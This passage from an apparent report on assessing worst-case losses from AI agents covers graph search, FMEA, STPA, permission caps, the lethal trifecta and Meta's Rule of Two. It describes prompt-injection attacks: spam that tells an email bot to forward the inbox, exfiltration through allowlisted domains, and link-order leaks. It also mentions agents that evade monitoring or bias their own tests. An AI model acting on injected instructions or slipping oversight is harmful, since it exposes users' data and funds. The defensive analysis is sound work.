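The shortcut assumes that nothing an attacker does takes away another option. The analyst can then track a list of facts, such as "the attacker can read customer records", instead of whole states. The program marks the facts true at the start, applies every action whose requirements are already marked, marks the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The work grows polynomially with the size of the network, while a search of all states grows exponentially.

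The shop's call limit breaks that assumption because each refund uses a call that could have copied records. Ammann and colleagues discuss an attack that similarly occupies a network port, but argue that a clever attacker can switch the port between uses. An attacker cannot reuse a call. If the shop used the shortcut anyway, it would count the loss of the whole database plus 900,000 euros in refunds, overstating the worst case by up to 400,000 euros. An overestimate is safe, but it might lead the shop to pay for protection it does not need.

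Some software now draws part of the graph automatically. Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of a scanner that labels each tool connected to an agent by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The scanner then looks for dangerous sequences. One is the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent like the shop's assistant reads untrusted instructions, has access to sensitive data and can send data to outsiders.

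Invariant Labs argues that an analyst has to consider every possible combination of tools, and 20 tools have more than a million combinations. To find the worst case, though, the analyst can usually assume the attacker has all 20, because an attacker with all of them can do anything an attacker with fewer can. Smaller combinations matter later, when the analyst wants to know which tool to remove. Toxic flow analysis is still fairly new. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (April 2026) describes it as a primary way to find unsafe data paths, but rates it only "Assess".

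### Changing the design

Jha and colleagues also studied how to find the smallest set of security measures that makes a network safe. They showed that this problem is equivalent to a known one called minimum hitting set. The analyst lists the steps that each possible attack needs, then looks for the smallest set of steps to block that includes at least one from every attack. Finding the exact answer can take far too long on a large network, so they give a faster method that finds an approximate answer.

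The shop's leak seems to need two steps, reading other people's records and sending them to an outsider, so blocking either one should prevent it. The table shows what happens when the designer repeats the search for each option. It assumes that the assistant handles each email separately and remembers nothing from the one before.

| Records the assistant may read | Where it may send email | Records an outsider could get in 30 minutes |
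|---|---|---|
| Any | Anywhere | 40,000 |
| Any | Only to the sender | 40,000 |
| Only the sender's | Anywhere | Up to 900, if the attacker can forge customers' addresses |
| Only the sender's | Only to the sender | None, unless the attacker controls a customer's mailbox |

The shop needs to restrict both replies and lookups. Restricting replies alone achieves nothing because the attacker can email the shop from their own address and receive everyone's records in reply. Restricting lookups alone helps much more, but an attacker who forges emails from customers can still have each customer's record sent elsewhere. That takes one lookup and one email per customer, so 1,800 calls yield 900 records.

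It therefore makes three changes. Ordinary code verifies who sent an email and gives the assistant only that customer's record. The same code sends replies only to that customer. The payment program stops issuing refunds once the day's total reaches 2,000 euros.

The assistant must not be able to influence which customer's record it gets. NCC Group advises having trusted code look up the user's ID and pass it to the tool, along with the login token from the user's session. If the assistant supplied the ID and other code checked it afterwards, a programmer could forget to add the check to one of the tools.

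The refund cap is like the limits companies already place on employees. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker. The employer expects that customers will sometimes fool the worker, so it sets rules and also uses software to limit how much the worker can refund. OpenAI suggests asking what controls a person in the same job would have, and giving the agent the same ones.

The designer then repeats the assessment. The attacker can still make 1,800 calls, but after four refunds of 500 euros the payment program refuses the rest. The worst financial loss falls from 900,000 euros to 4,000. This is twice the daily cap of 2,000 euros, because an attack that starts at ten to midnight can use up two days' refunds within half an hour. The shop can fix this by applying the cap to any 24-hour period.

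The shop also needs to reassess its detection time. It expected to notice 1,800 refunds in half an hour, but it might not notice four a day. If staff check the refunds once a month, an attacker could take 60,000 euros before anyone finds out, which is above the owner's limit of 10,000. With the improved cap, staff would have to check at least every five days to keep losses within that limit.

The second pass may also find a data flow missing from the first diagram. Suppose the assistant keeps notes between emails. An attacker who controls the assistant could save each customer's record in the notes while answering that customer, then include them all in a reply to the attacker. The records would leak even though both restrictions worked as intended. The assistant therefore has to start each email without notes from earlier ones, or the code has to keep separate notes for each customer.

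### What remains in the shop example

The assistant can still write anything in a reply. It might promise a customer 5,000 euros in compensation, say that a dangerous product is safe, or link to a fake login page. The refund cap does not limit these losses because they depend on what the customer does next and on whether the shop has to honour the promise. If the assistant sent 1,800 replies that each promised 500 euros, and the shop honoured them all, the cost would again be 900,000 euros. The shop could have ordinary code write every sentence about money from a template, but the assistant would then be less useful and could still mislead people about other things.

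The next problem is forged senders. Anyone can type a customer's address into the "From" line of an email, so the code has to verify the sender another way, such as by checking the mail provider's digital signature. Someone who has stolen a customer's mailbox password would still pass that check and could obtain that customer's record.

If the check fails altogether, the damage depends on which address the shop's code replies to. The sender of an email can specify a separate address for replies. If the code uses that address, a forger can collect up to 900 customers' records in half an hour, as in the third row of the table. If the code replies only to the address in the customer's record, the forger receives nothing, although the customer may get a puzzling email.

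The refund cap also lets an attacker delay honest customers' refunds by using up the day's 2,000 euros in four seconds. Raising the cap would make this harder but would increase the amount an attacker could steal. The shop could instead limit each refund to what the customer paid for the order, and pass further requests to staff once the assistant reaches the cap. The attacker could still cause delays, but the shop can apologise and pay the refunds later.

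Under the owner's limits, refund theft is now tolerable if staff check often enough, and a delay is tolerable too. False promises are harder to judge because nobody has set a maximum for them. The owner also has to decide whether a leak through a stolen mailbox counts, since the thief could probably read the shop's earlier emails to that customer anyway.

### Asset-centric threat modelling

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, 2025) proposes a related, asset-centric method, in which the analyst starts from the things that need protection. An asset can be valuable in itself, like customer data, or because it protects something else, like the key that decrypts that data.

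The analyst goes through each stage of an AI system's life, from collecting training data to running the finished model. For every asset, they record what an attacker could do by exploiting known weaknesses, such as read the asset, change it, or only add to it. These records form the "adversary footprint".

Separately, the analyst builds a collection of known attacks and records the minimum that an attacker needs to carry out each one. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the attacker must add examples to the training data and later put the trigger into the model's input, but does not need to read or alter anyone else's data. If the footprint covers everything an attack needs, that attack is a threat to the system.

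The main advantage is that the analyst can reuse the footprint. When somebody publishes a new attack, the analyst compares its requirements with the existing list instead of studying the whole product again. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast this with ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques from the research organisation MITRE, which analysts have to apply to their product one attack at a time. They also say a hardware expert who knows little about AI can contribute, since it is easier to say "an attacker could change the model's weights" than to list every attack this makes possible.

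For the shop, the method would show how prompt injection could lead to data theft, and by which routes. It would not produce the figure of 900,000 euros, because its matching algorithm does not use the number of calls or the size of a refund, so raising the refund limit to 5,000 euros would not change the result.

The method also finds only attacks that somebody has described. If the collection contains nothing about using up a refund budget, the analyst will miss that problem. A graph search starts from the operations the assistant can perform, so it reaches the state in which the budget is empty, but it flags that state only if the designer has counted delayed refunds as a harm. The algorithm in the paper also checks each attack against a fixed footprint, without adding what one successful attack would gain before it tests the next. The shortcut that Ammann and colleagues proposed adds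 those gains, so it finds chains of attacks.

The two methods also treat suppliers differently. An analyst using the asset-centric method may assume less tampering with a purchased model if the supplier has a good reputation, records show where the model came from, or many others use and study it. These reasons concern only the likelihood of tampering, so a worst-case assessment would ignore them when estimating impact.

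The paper's case study, of a system that answers questions from a company's documents, shows the same difference. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that the documents were well protected but that clever prompts might get past the content filter, so they concluded that the company should concentrate on the filter. In a worst-case assessment, the assessor would assume that the filter fails and work out which documents the model could then reveal, and to whom.

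But the asset-centric method is better at helping the analyst notice what could be lost. Suppose the shop had trained its assistant on old customer emails. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that models memorise some of their training data and that attackers can extract it. The redesigned assistant could then reveal one customer's address to another without looking up any record, and neither the lookup restriction nor the reply restriction would prevent it. The shop's designer missed this because the diagram showed how the assistant runs but not how it was made. If the designer had listed the assets at each stage of the model's life before drawing the diagram, the list would have included the old emails, and the shop could have removed customers' details from them before training.

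## How are consequences traced through the rest of the system?

The assessment of the shop's assistant covered what the assistant could do directly, such as paying refunds and sending emails. A bad output can also do harm when other programs or people act on it, so the designer has to follow the output until it stops having effects.

Suppose the shop has expanded the system. After each email, the assistant saves a note in that customer's record. A second AI component, the delivery agent, reads the notes and books parcels. Staff read a daily summary that the assistant writes, and they can suspend the assistant.

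### Routes that a bad output can take

Consequences spread most directly through later tool calls. If a customer has two orders and the assistant picks the wrong one, it refunds that order and then cancels its delivery. The customer loses a parcel they wanted, even though the payment program and the delivery system both work correctly.

Stored memory makes a failure last longer. In the earlier bound on losses, $T$ was the time until someone stopped the component. If the assistant has saved a false delivery address in 900 records, suspending the assistant does not end the loss, because the delivery agent keeps sending parcels to that address. $T$ now runs until someone corrects the last false record, and installing a better model does not shorten it.

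*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower version of this at a company whose agent writes software. The agent reads the existing code before each task, so its own earlier work gradually becomes the example it follows. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias can end up in the tests meant to catch it.

A failure can also spread through other agents. Since the delivery agent reads the assistant's notes, the designer has to count the delivery agent's permissions among the attacker's. If that agent can order stock, the worst case includes large, unwanted orders, even though the assistant has no permission to buy anything.

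Consequences can spread through people because they rely on what they read. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who sees an agent's explanation next to its code tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. They think this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time, though they had no data on real reviews. The shop's staff have a similar problem if they know about the assistant's work only from its own summary.

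A shared supplier can spread one failure to many owners at once. Suppose 5,000 shops use the same model, and each could lose at most 10,000 euros. Each owner may find that loss tolerable, but an attack that works on all of the shops could take 50 million euros in total, a figure that no shop's own assessment would contain.

### Following one failed part forward

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest ways to trace consequences. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949. The analyst lists the system's parts and the ways each part can fail, then records what each failure does to the next part and finally to the whole system. For the step in which the shop's assistant saves a note, the analyst might write:

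| Failure | Effect on the delivery agent | Effect on the shop and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves no note | It uses the old address | A parcel goes to a customer's former home |
| The assistant saves a wrong address | It books a parcel to that address | A stranger gets the parcel |
| An attacker chooses the note | It may follow instructions in the note | Anything the delivery agent is able to do |

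Most analysts would write only the first two rows, which describe accidents. The bottom row makes the table a worst-case assessment. It also has the least definite answer, because the analyst has to list the delivery agent's permissions before filling it in.

Traditional FMEA then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. A wrong address might score $4 \times 6 \times 5 = 120$, while the assistant telling a customer that a dangerous product is safe might score $10 \times 1 \times 8 = 80$. A team that starts with the highest combined score would fix the addresses first, although the false advice could kill someone. A designer looking for the worst case should sort the failures by severity alone.

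FMEA also tends to miss combinations of failures, because the analyst usually considers one failure at a time. In the redesigned shop, a forger can collect customers' records if the sender check and the restriction on reply addresses both fail, but gets nothing if only one does. An analyst could check combinations too, but 20 possible failures make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### Looking for unsafe commands

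System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from a theory of accidents that emphasises poor control and unsafe interactions between parts that may each be working as designed.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what information comes back. After that, the analyst goes through every command on the diagram, looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one. For the command with which the shop's staff suspend the assistant, the four ways are:

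| How a command can be unsafe | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Staff leave the assistant running while it sends out false safety advice |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | Staff suspend the assistant during a product recall, and customers get no warning |
| Someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff suspend the assistant after it has sent 1,800 bad replies |
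| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff restart the assistant before anyone has corrected its false notes |

STPA's main advantage is that it can find accidents in which nothing has failed. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle that can catch fire, and 400 customers email the shop. The assistant correctly requests a 50-euro refund for each of them. The payment program correctly stops after 40 refunds, when it reaches its daily cap of 2,000 euros. The assistant then follows its instructions and tells the other customers to keep the kettle until their refund arrives. The last customers get their money on the tenth day, and some of them will have kept using a dangerous kettle until then.

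An FMEA would not include this case, because no part failed. An STPA analyst could find it by considering when the payment program's refusal of a refund would be unsafe. The cap that kept losses from theft tolerable also caused the delay, so the designer has to repeat the analysis after adding a safeguard.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI component can both control others and be controlled. The delivery agent sends commands to the courier and receives commands from staff. The analyst has to examine both roles, including the agent's model of the courier and what staff believe about the agent.

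STPA covers only the controllers and commands the analyst has drawn. Carlucci and colleagues accept that another analyst working from the same documents could draw a different diagram and find different hazards. STPA also does not identify the worst outcome. It would show that staff might suspend the assistant too late, but the designer would still have to calculate how much could go wrong by then, for example with the graph search.

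### A coding agent and a drone swarm

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They based the company's safeguards on documents that real developers have published. One unsafe command they found is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done harm. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because an alert can wait in a queue or the company's rules can require several people to agree first. Their sources describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, long enough for the shop's assistant to make 1,800 calls.

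They also looked for gaps in authority. In the published documents, somebody can temporarily expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody has a matching power to reduce it. A company may have someone with that power without saying so publicly.

The third method, functional resonance analysis, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions to access rules, engineers might delete alerts that never caught anything, and reviewers might get more code to check in the same hours. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. This is a serious problem for any worst-case assessment done only once, because every exception is a new permission, and the residual worst case can grow without anyone deciding to redesign the system.

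None of these problems was identified by observing a real company. Carlucci and colleagues say that only developers have the records needed to find out whether the problems occur. Functional resonance analysis also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring.

STPA-Sec extends STPA to cover attackers by looking for attacks that could cause each unsafe command. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham tested it in an exercise at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2026). The system was a swarm of drones guarding a military base. A vision model detected people and objects, an AI agent directed the flights, and one human operator supervised the swarm. A defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections. An attacking team,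 which knew only part of the design, used a modified version.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. In one attack, intruders dressed as the base's own troops, which failed because the defenders had given their troops identifying tags. In another, the intruders wore patterns designed to confuse the vision model. Without practical tests, the exercise could not determine whether that would work. A third attack used decoys to lure a drone away from the real intruders. This was another case where every part worked but the defense still failed, because the drone was designed to investigate anything ambiguous.

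Several of the attackers' proposals relied on slower routes through a system, such as corrupting the agent's memory with false alarms or swamping the operator with alerts from many drones at once. An assessment that looked only at the model's immediate output would miss both.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. It evidently helped with 10 of the 21 attacks, but no other defending team tried a different method for comparison. The 48 percent success rate comes from one exercise and is weak evidence of how often real attacks on drones would succeed. The more useful result is that trained defenders missed over half the attacks, so a designer should not treat a finished STPA as a complete list of possible attacks.

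### Using language models to do the analysis

STPA is slow. If the shop's staff, assistant and delivery agent have four commands each, the analyst has to check each of the 12 commands in four ways and fill in 48 entries before looking for causes. Some engineers therefore have language models write the first draft.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary code creates a blank for every combination of a command and a way it could be unsafe, and a model fills in the blanks. The model cannot skip an entry, although it can fill one in badly. On three systems, including an infusion pump and a car's automatic brakes, the tersest of five models listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system and the most thorough listed 183. These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. A longer list is not always better,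 but a company that used only the tersest model could easily miss something important.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. One hazard was that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis, a form of prompt injection aimed at the safety analyst. They turned the hazards into 29 rules for the tool, such as keeping a log of every call to a model. When a strong pair of models repeated the self-analysis, the text they produced matched 26 of the 29 rules, compared with 15 for a weaker pair.

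These scores come from a keyword search, so they measure whether the models mentioned a topic, not whether the analysis was correct. In an earlier test, the tool seemed to find more of its own hazards when it was given more rules, but the effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with less randomness. The weaker pair matched 6 of the 8 rules about the tool's own management when it was given no rules, and 3 when it was given all of them. Further runs suggested that much of the variation was noise, which is a good reason to run such a tool several times and have an engineer check the results.

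### Working backwards from a failure

After an incident, someone has to trace the harm back to its source. For example, if a shop's system saves a false address, the shop doesn't know which other records to correct until it knows which component saved that address.

Chowdhury and D’Souza (2026), in *SETA*, propose a method for systems in which several models work in sequence. A tester runs a photograph through the system, alters the photograph slightly, for example by adding fog, and runs it again. Each model has a rule about what should stay the same. A model that reads speed signs, for instance, should still read the same number. The test fails if any model breaks its rule. The score for model $i$ is

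$$FC_i = \frac{\text{failed tests in which model } i \text{ broke its rule}}{\text{all failed tests}}$$

and its share of the blame is $FC_i$ divided by the sum of all the models' scores. Suppose 100 tests fail. If the model that finds signs broke its rule in 80 of them and the model that reads signs broke its rule in 40, their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so they get two thirds and one third of the blame.

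That division can be misleading. If the reading model failed only because the finding model sent it the wrong part of the photograph, all the blame should go to the finding model. Chowdhury and D'Souza accept that their scores show correlation and do not prove what caused a failure.

The method was tested on a rail inspection system with one model that finds objects and five that classify them, using railway photographs with artificial fog, snow and blur. The model that finds objects was particularly vulnerable to fog. Only two of the five classifiers ran during the experiments, so the other three received a score of zero, which could make an untested model look reliable. In a separate check, the method estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers to within two percentage points. But it misidentified the weakest, because two of them were almost equally accurate, at 79.84 and 80.00 percent.

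Faults are harder to trace through agents that exchange text. In experiments described in *POIROT* (2026), researchers planted faults among agents in a clinical rehabilitation system. When there were several faults at once, the best method identified them correctly only 29 percent of the time. The first agent in the sequence, which made the diagnosis, was especially easy to overlook. In 60 trials where it was involved in the fault, each of three models, acting as the sole investigator, got the answer exactly right at most twice. They usually attributed the fault to a later agent or reported no fault. The POIROT method got 15 of the 60 right with each model.

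These rates come from faults planted in a test system, so they may differ elsewhere. They still suggest that an owner who asks a model what went wrong could easily repair the component where the harm appeared and leave the source running. It is more reliable to have ordinary code record which component wrote each note and what that component had read beforehand. The shop could then find every record that a compromised assistant had changed, without working out why it made the changes.

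### When many systems share a supplier

Failures can spread through shared suppliers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. This was an accident in ordinary software, so it shows only that one supplier's failure can stop many organisations at once.

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates what might happen if an attacker compromised a company that supplies AI to banks. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software to banks for detecting financial crime. The simulation has 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, all invented, and the largest vendor serves 194 of the banks. A compromised vendor can infect other vendors and disrupt the banks it serves. Disrupted banks then pass losses to banks that have lent to them or otherwise depend on them. The averages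 over 150 runs were:

| Importance of the vendor attacked first | Banks disrupted at the peak | Banks that failed | Loss (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Medium | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Low | 12 | 0 | 0 |

An attack on ten minor vendors at once disrupted only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss. Doubling the time vendors took to fix the problem raised the average loss from compromising a major vendor by about 45 percent.

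The results depend heavily on how the attack spreads between vendors. Leytes assumes that a compromised vendor can infect any other vendor that serves one of the same banks, with a probability of $\alpha = 0.10$ at each step. A vendor has on average $k = 41$ such neighbours, and recovers with a probability of $\gamma = 0.18$ at each step. Each infected vendor would then infect

$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha k}{\gamma} = \frac{0.10 \times 41}{0.18} \approx 22.8$$

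others if none had recovered or been infected already. That is higher than the usual estimates for measles. Two companies do not normally give each other access to their systems just because they have a customer in common, so the assumption seems much too pessimistic for most attacks. If $\alpha$ were zero, the attack could reach banks only through the first vendor, though the banks could still pass losses to each other.

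Leytes says that none of the figures is a forecast for a real institution. The simulation's most credible conclusion is qualitative: an attack on one vendor serving most of the banks can do more damage than attacks on several small ones. Supporting an estimate of 1.6 trillion dollars would need real data about which vendors banks use and how an attack could move between them.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but give their own views, analyze the problem mathematically. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing something harmful in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail in a typical year, and the chance that more than 30 fail is below one in a million. If the agents instead share a model with a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of affecting all of them in a given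 year, the average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 agents fail in a year when the flaw takes effect. Adding more agents that use the same model does not reduce this risk.

A failure can also spread from agent to agent. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about five in total. If the average is above one, the outbreak can keep growing until few uncompromised agents remain. A bank can lower the average by separating its agents into groups that cannot reach each other's systems. Nagaraj and Lee warn that this may not be enough if the agents can still exchange messages, because a compromised agent can persuade another to do something harmful without breaking into it.

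One paper concludes that only prevention, not monitoring, can protect against irreversible harm. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. That assumption does not hold for money transfers if a person has to approve each one before the money leaves. The paper uses illustrative numbers and does not fit its theory to real agents.

They mainly recommend limiting in advance how many institutions depend on any one model. Buying from different suppliers would help only partly, since their models share many errors. They also argue that institutions will spend too little on prevention if each considers only its own losses. The same problem arises with the 5,000 shops, because each owner can reasonably stop assessing once a loss of 10,000 euros is tolerable. A regulator or the supplier would therefore have to assess the combined loss of 50 million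 euros.

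## Which limits on permissions lower the worst case?

A shop can cap its assistant's refunds, but the procurement agent described earlier needs more limits because it could modify contracts as well as approve payments. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at installation, and its other agents had since come to trust whatever this one did. The example comes from guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies published on 1 May 2026.

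Suppose the agent can approve one payment a minute, of up to 20,000 euros, from an account that holds 6 million. Staff check the account once a day. An attacker who controls the agent could empty the account in five hours. The table shows how much each kind of limit would reduce that loss if the company used it alone.

| Limit | Example | Most the attacker could take (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,000,000 |
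| Withdraw the tool | The agent prepares payments and a clerk approves them | 0 without the clerk's help |
| Narrow its scope | The agent can pay only open orders, worth 300,000 in total | 300,000, and only by way of a supplier |
| Cap the amount | Payments stop at 50,000 in any 24 hours | 50,000 by the next check |
| Delay the action | The bank holds each payment for 48 hours | 0 if staff notice at the next check |
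| Let the permission expire | Permission to pay lasts ten minutes | 200,000 for each permission obtained |

### How each limit can fail

Withdrawing the payment tool is the most reliable limit because it leaves no threshold or timer to get wrong. But this agent can still edit contracts, so it could replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's, and a clerk who trusted the contract would then pay the attacker. The company would have to withdraw the permission to edit contracts too, or keep the bank details where the agent cannot change them.

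OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a "logged out mode" in which the agent browses without the user's credentials and so cannot act in their accounts. Willison called this mode "very smart" in *Prompt injection* (2025), although he is sceptical of browser agents in general.

Narrowing a tool's scope lowers the worst case only if attackers can't exploit what the tool is still allowed to do. Many companies let an agent contact only approved websites, but attackers have repeatedly found ways to send data out through those sites. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes one list that included an expired domain, so researchers could buy it and receive the data themselves. Another list included a service where anyone can open an account and store files.

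Anthropic limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul found that the choice of links could still carry information. He extracted a user's name, home city and employer by persuading the model to follow links in a certain order. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

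A cap on payments should apply to their total, since an attacker can split a large payment into many small ones. It should also cover all copies of the agent together, because some agents can start others. Ten agents with a cap of 50,000 euros each could pay out 500,000. Caps suit money because every euro is worth the same, but a cap of 20 documents a day does little to protect a company if one of them is its secret bid for a contract.

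Delays and caps work well together. Let $c$ be the cap per day, $D$ the number of days for which the bank holds each payment, and $T$ the number of days until staff notice the attack. Payments from the last $D$ days have not left yet, so the final loss is at most

$$c \times \max(0,\; T - D)$$

With a daily cap of 50,000 euros and a two-day hold on payments, the company loses nothing if staff notice a problem after one day and 150,000 euros if they notice after five. The agent must not be able to shorten the hold or hide payments from staff. For similar reasons, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it.

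Staff can also reverse some actions after they take effect. If ordinary code keeps every old version of a contract, staff can restore the right one, although the company may have to honour a bad version it has already signed. No delay or backup helps once a secret has left the company.

Expiring permissions usually take the form of short-lived credentials. A credential is a key or token that a program presents to show that it may do something. A thief who copies a permanent credential can keep using it after the company shuts the agent down. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends credentials that expire when the job ends and cover only the resources and operations the job needs.

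These limits fail if the agent can get another credential just by asking. The service that issues credentials has to check each request against something the agent does not control, such as an order that a staff member has entered. Programs must also recheck permissions instead of relying on earlier results. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent checks its permissions at startup and keeps using the result, so an attacker who compromises one component later can still manage customers' accounts.

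### The lethal trifecta

To find the dangerous agents quickly among dozens, an organisation can look for those that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) proposed this check in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and Invariant Labs' scanner detects the same combination. If the designer removes any one of these capabilities, data theft that depends on all three fails.

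GitHub's official connector for AI agents combined all three capabilities. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes that revealed that code. Willison lists similar weaknesses in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, which he considers the easiest capability to remove without making the agent much less useful.

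The danger comes from the combination of capabilities, so a supplier that checks only its own tool cannot rule it out. For example, a user might have an agent that can read private files and web pages but cannot send anything. If the user then connects a harmless-looking tool for posting messages, the agent has all three capabilities. The designer has to check the combination again whenever somebody adds a tool.

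The trifecta covers only data theft. The procurement agent could pay a criminal without revealing any secret, and an agent that can delete files could destroy a company's records without sending anything.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover harmful actions. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
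- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or paying a bill. An agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties within a session, meaning the work done in one context window. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the designer must find another reliable way to check them.

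Meta's main example is Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with hidden instructions to collect and forward the inbox's private contents. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. Removing any one property stops this attack, but each resulting version of the bot has different weaknesses.

In the BC version, Email-Bot reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The bot can still read private mail and send replies, so an attacker who steals a friend's account can get everything the bot can read. The user also loses summaries of messages from everyone else, which may be most of the inbox.

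In the AC version, the bot can read anything and send messages, but it has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in Meta's example of a test environment. Injected instructions may still work, but there is nothing worth stealing. This version is nearly useless for handling someone's real email. It suits a research agent better, because that agent can browse the web in a sandbox where the user is not logged in to anything.

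In the AB version, the bot reads all the mail but can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The bot remains mostly as useful as before. The injected text can still make it write a false summary, and a careless user might approve the attacker's message.

Data can also leak through messages to trusted recipients. According to Willison, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening such an email could send data to an attacker. Almost anyone would have listed the user's own address as a safe recipient.

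Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to this label for the pair A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things), since an agent with both may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

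The rule is sound on Ayzenberg's reading, but the designer has to decide which systems count as sensitive. For instance, a company's public account is a sensitive system if an agent could use it to post a false profit warning. That agent has property B even if it sees nothing private, so it has all three.

Meta took the name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which says that code written for the Chromium browser may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language, meaning one in which a small bug can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory. Browser developers can often solve the problem by switching to a safe language, but no such switch is available for a language model. If the model counts as the unsafe part, Chromium's rule allows either untrusted input or high privilege, but not both. Meta's rule is more permissive because its AB configuration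 lets an agent read both strangers' messages and private files.

An agent's permissions can sometimes change during a session. Meta describes an agent that first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. The change has to be one-way because text from the internet remains in the context window.

The rule protects much less against ordinary mistakes. Meta's third example is a programming agent that can change production systems, the ones a company's customers rely on. It complies as a BC configuration because a filter admits only data from trusted authors. But it could still misunderstand a request and delete a production database. Meta says the rule is not sufficient protection against mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges or spam, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing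 it.

The rule also doesn't measure the extent of each property. An agent has B whether it can read one calendar or every email in the company, so a designer who has satisfied the rule still needs to calculate how much loss the agent could cause.

### Dropping to the privileges of the author

The rule of thumb that David C cites, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose content it reads, is stricter. If the context window contains text from several people, the agent should keep only the permissions that all of them have:

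$$P_{\text{agent}} = \bigcap_{a \in A} P(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of people who wrote anything in the context window, and $P(a)$ is what person $a$ may do.

Suppose a manager's AI assistant can read her mailbox, see her calendar and book meetings. Her colleagues may see the calendar and book meetings. Strangers may do neither, but they can write to her and get a reply. After the assistant reads a colleague's email, it keeps access to the calendar but loses access to the mailbox. After it reads a stranger's email, it can only reply. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the assistant has to treat the text as the stranger's.

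The rule can still allow a leak if a designer applies it only to future actions. The assistant might have read a confidential email before it opened the stranger's message. Dropping the assistant's privileges does not remove that email from the context window, and its one remaining permission is enough to send the contents to the stranger. The assistant therefore needs a new session before it reads anything from someone less privileged.

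This limit can defeat the product's purpose. For example, when a stranger asks for a meeting on Tuesday, the assistant is not allowed to check the manager's calendar. Designers can recover some of the lost usefulness by keeping the stranger's text away from the part of the system that holds the permissions.

### The customer service comparison

In March 2026, OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker. In its example, some customers falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and others threaten the worker. The employer's software limits the refunds each customer can get and flags emails that look like phishing.

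OpenAI uses this comparison because the best prompt injections now resemble ordinary deception. Filters that classify incoming text usually miss them, since spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. A refund limit caps the loss even if nobody recognises the lie.

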